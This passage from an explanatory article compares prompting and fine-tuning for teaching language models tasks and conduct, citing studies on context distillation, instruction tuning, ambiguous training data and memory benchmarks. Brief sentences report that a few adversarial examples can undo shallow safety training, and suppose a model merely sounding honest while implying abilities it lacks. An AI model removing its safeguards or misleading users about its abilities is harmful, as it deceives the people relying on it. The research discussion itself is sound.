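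The main experiments used one model from 2024, and the nonsense words may have made some tasks unusually hard. Earlier studies had found that several other models also failed to reverse facts they were trained on.

### Training a model to keep using its prompt

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's in-context learning. For example, a translation model fine-tuned on a company's old documents may no longer benefit from a corrected translation in the prompt. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to avoid this. Each training case includes some solved examples in the prompt, so fine-tuning also trains the model to use them.

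In one study, researchers trained four open models to translate from English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German, and ran further tests on writing database queries and interpreting requests. The results depended on how they chose the examples for each training prompt.

The models trained with random examples in their prompts gradually learned to ignore them, because the examples rarely helped during training. Even a closely related example then gave these models almost no benefit, and they did worse with one than models fine-tuned without examples in the prompt.

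Models given the most similar examples available kept using the prompt, but they usually did worse when a new input had no close match. They were also more likely to copy an example's answer regardless of whether it applied. The researchers tested for this copying by shuffling the answers so that none was paired with its own input.

Training on a mixture of prompts worked best. Some had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones. The researchers also added a few paraphrases of the input with the correct answer. The resulting models were competitive or better at every level of similarity. They had to learn the task in their weights to handle prompts without helpful examples, and to recognise a useful example when there was one. Fine-tuning on ambiguous prompts may have helped in AmbiBench for a similar reason.

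A company that expects to keep correcting its model after training should therefore include both relevant and irrelevant examples in the training prompts. The training set still needs disambiguating examples.

### Can a few conversations set a model's general conduct?

A chat assistant has to respond well to requests that nobody can list in advance. Researchers have also tried to teach this general behavior with examples in the prompt.

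In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before each request to their base models. The conversations ran to 4,600 words and took up about three quarters of the 8,192-token context window. The prompt improved the models' scores on tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and reduced toxic language. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. They seem to have picked up a character from the examples and carried it over to new situations.

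To free the space in the window, the researchers trained the model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it had made with it. They called this *context distillation*, and its training loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the two models' predictions match. Fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would instead teach the model to expect text like them, rather than to act as if it had just read them. The distilled model kept most of the prompt's benefit. People comparing the two versions preferred the one with the prompt about 53% of the time.

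Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting would be enough. They worried that a model might only imitate honest-sounding text, for example by implying that it could book a flight when it couldn't. This is another case of underspecification, because conversations with an honest assistant fit both "be honest about what you can do" and "sound like an honest assistant".

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, were more optimistic about prompting. They had a Llama 2 chat model write answers and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each point. The two models' choices matched on 77.7% of tokens, and 92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among the base model's top three. The differences were mostly in stylistic words such as "However" and words used for refusals. They concluded that instruction tuning mainly teaches style, and tried replacing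 the tuning with a prompt containing three examples and a list of rules. On their own test, some base models with this prompt matched or beat instruction-tuned models.

The token counts make the models look more alike than they are, because at every step the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. If the chat model opened with "Sorry", the base model would probably continue with a refusal, even if it would never have started one.

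Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the prompt on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the nine pairs of models.

| Model | First answer: base model with prompt | First answer: instruction-tuned | Follow-up: base model with prompt | Follow-up: instruction-tuned |
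|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The instruction-tuned version won seven of the nine comparisons on first answers and all nine on follow-ups. The prompt also improved the first answers less than it seemed to. Lin and colleagues generated text with settings that always picked the most probable token and discouraged repetition. With those settings, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with the prompt.

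The follow-up answers were weak partly because the examples all ended after one answer. When the researchers extended the examples to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the 7.73 of its instruction-tuned version. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on first answers, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

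The finding that instruction tuning changes few tokens looks more worrying in light of later work. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and that fine-tuning on as few as 10 adversarial examples can undo it. Even if safety training is this shallow, it doesn't follow that a prompt can adequately replace it.

Three examples in a prompt may be enough to make a base model answer like an assistant, but some researchers who want its good conduct to hold up under pressure are changing earlier stages of its training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pretraining text portrayed AI differently. Models pretrained on positive accounts of AI stayed better aligned even after all the models received the same further training, which included 2.15 million conversations. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with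 Value Representations* (2026) cites several other studies in which training on large synthetic datasets before the usual final stage made good conduct more robust.

### Training data can fit two rules as well

Fine-tuning doesn't remove the ambiguity in a set of examples. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in machine learning generally, where models that do equally well on data like their training set can still behave differently from one another in real use.

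*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 training cases, each with two input numbers and an answer halfway between them. For example, 8 and 12 give 10. The rule could be "add 2 to the first number" or "subtract 2 from the second". The test uses pairs such as 17 and 5, for which the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

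They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on these cases in several ways. The table shows how often the model followed the rule they wanted on test prompts that never stated it.

| Training method | Wanted: use the first number | Wanted: use the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Each example preceded by a sentence saying which number to use | 54.2% | 51.6% |
| Each example preceded by the right principle and the one to avoid | 77.9% | 77.4% |
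| Separate training signals for the right and wrong principles | 96.3% | 100.0% |

With examples alone, the model used the first number about twice as often as the second. This is a feature bias like the ones Si and colleagues measured in prompts. Adding a sentence about which number to use helped little, probably because the model could get every training answer right without using that sentence.

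The most successful method shows the model three versions of each case. One has no added sentence, one states the right principle and one states the wrong principle. Training minimises

$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-),$$

where $L_0$, $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the model's errors in predicting the correct answer in the three versions, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the added signals. The minus sign is important. It rewards the model for finding the answer less likely when the prompt states the wrong principle. When Gao and colleagues kept all three versions but trained the model to give the correct answer in each, it followed the wanted rule only 60.0% of the time for the first number and 84.2% for the second.

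The method helped less on a harder problem. In invented medical cases, the text sometimes suggested a diagnosis early on. The suggestion was right in 70% of the training cases that had one, but always wrong at test time. The method raised accuracy on these misleading cases from 37.0% to 45.2%. The same model scored 68.2% without any suggestion, so the suggestions still misled it. The method did better on real online comments about gender, where it helped two models detect toxic comments more accurately.

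The user has to state both the right principle and the tempting wrong one. Someone who can do that for film reviews can instead write a few negative reviews labelled 1. The method is more useful where contrasting cases are hard to collect, as they may be in medicine.

Checking each training example separately isn't enough either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that models could give unsafe or discriminatory answers after fine-tuning on examples that were acceptable in their original context. A model trained on an answer that is right in one setting can learn to give it in every setting. For example, a frank description of a poison's effects might suit a hospital toxicologist but not an anonymous user who has just threatened someone. Training data with only the toxicologist's questions doesn't teach the model when to withhold that description.

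### Keeping what the model has learned

A model that learns a task from its prompt loses what it learned when the conversation ends, unless the user or some software saves the material and supplies it again. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new lasting ones.

Software can work around this by keeping a record of earlier work. Snorkel AI's Continual Learning Bench measures how much such a record helps, and plain in-context learning took the top two places on it. One of its six tasks has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that remembers these quirks can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so some of what the system remembers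 becomes wrong.

The benchmark runs each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with memory}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible one. A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, when the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%.

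| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Notepad that the model updates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Notepad that the model updates | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |
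| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. The researchers conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for the notepads and ACE, but Mem0 matched the full history with the same model, and the margins of error are wide.

In many of the failures, the systems learned the wrong thing. They often drew a conclusion from their first few cases and kept it even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In a task about patient survival, they barely improved and seemed to be misled by accidental correlations. Although the systems collected their own examples, those examples could also fit more than one rule.

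None of the systems changed the model's weights, so the benchmark can't show whether training would have worked better. The strongest models it tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, now have more capable successors.

A user with a stable task can get lasting results by saving a good prompt or fine-tuning the model. The saved prompt is easier to correct. If the website owner decides that television reviews should count as film reviews, they can change one line of the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model may need another training run. It therefore makes sense to start with a saved prompt and record every correction. Once the rule stops changing, fine-tuning is worth trying if the prompt is too expensive to run, the examples no longer fit in the context window, or the model still makes mistakes that the prompt already covers. The recorded corrections are worth including in the training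 set because they often show where the model's guess differs from the user's rule.
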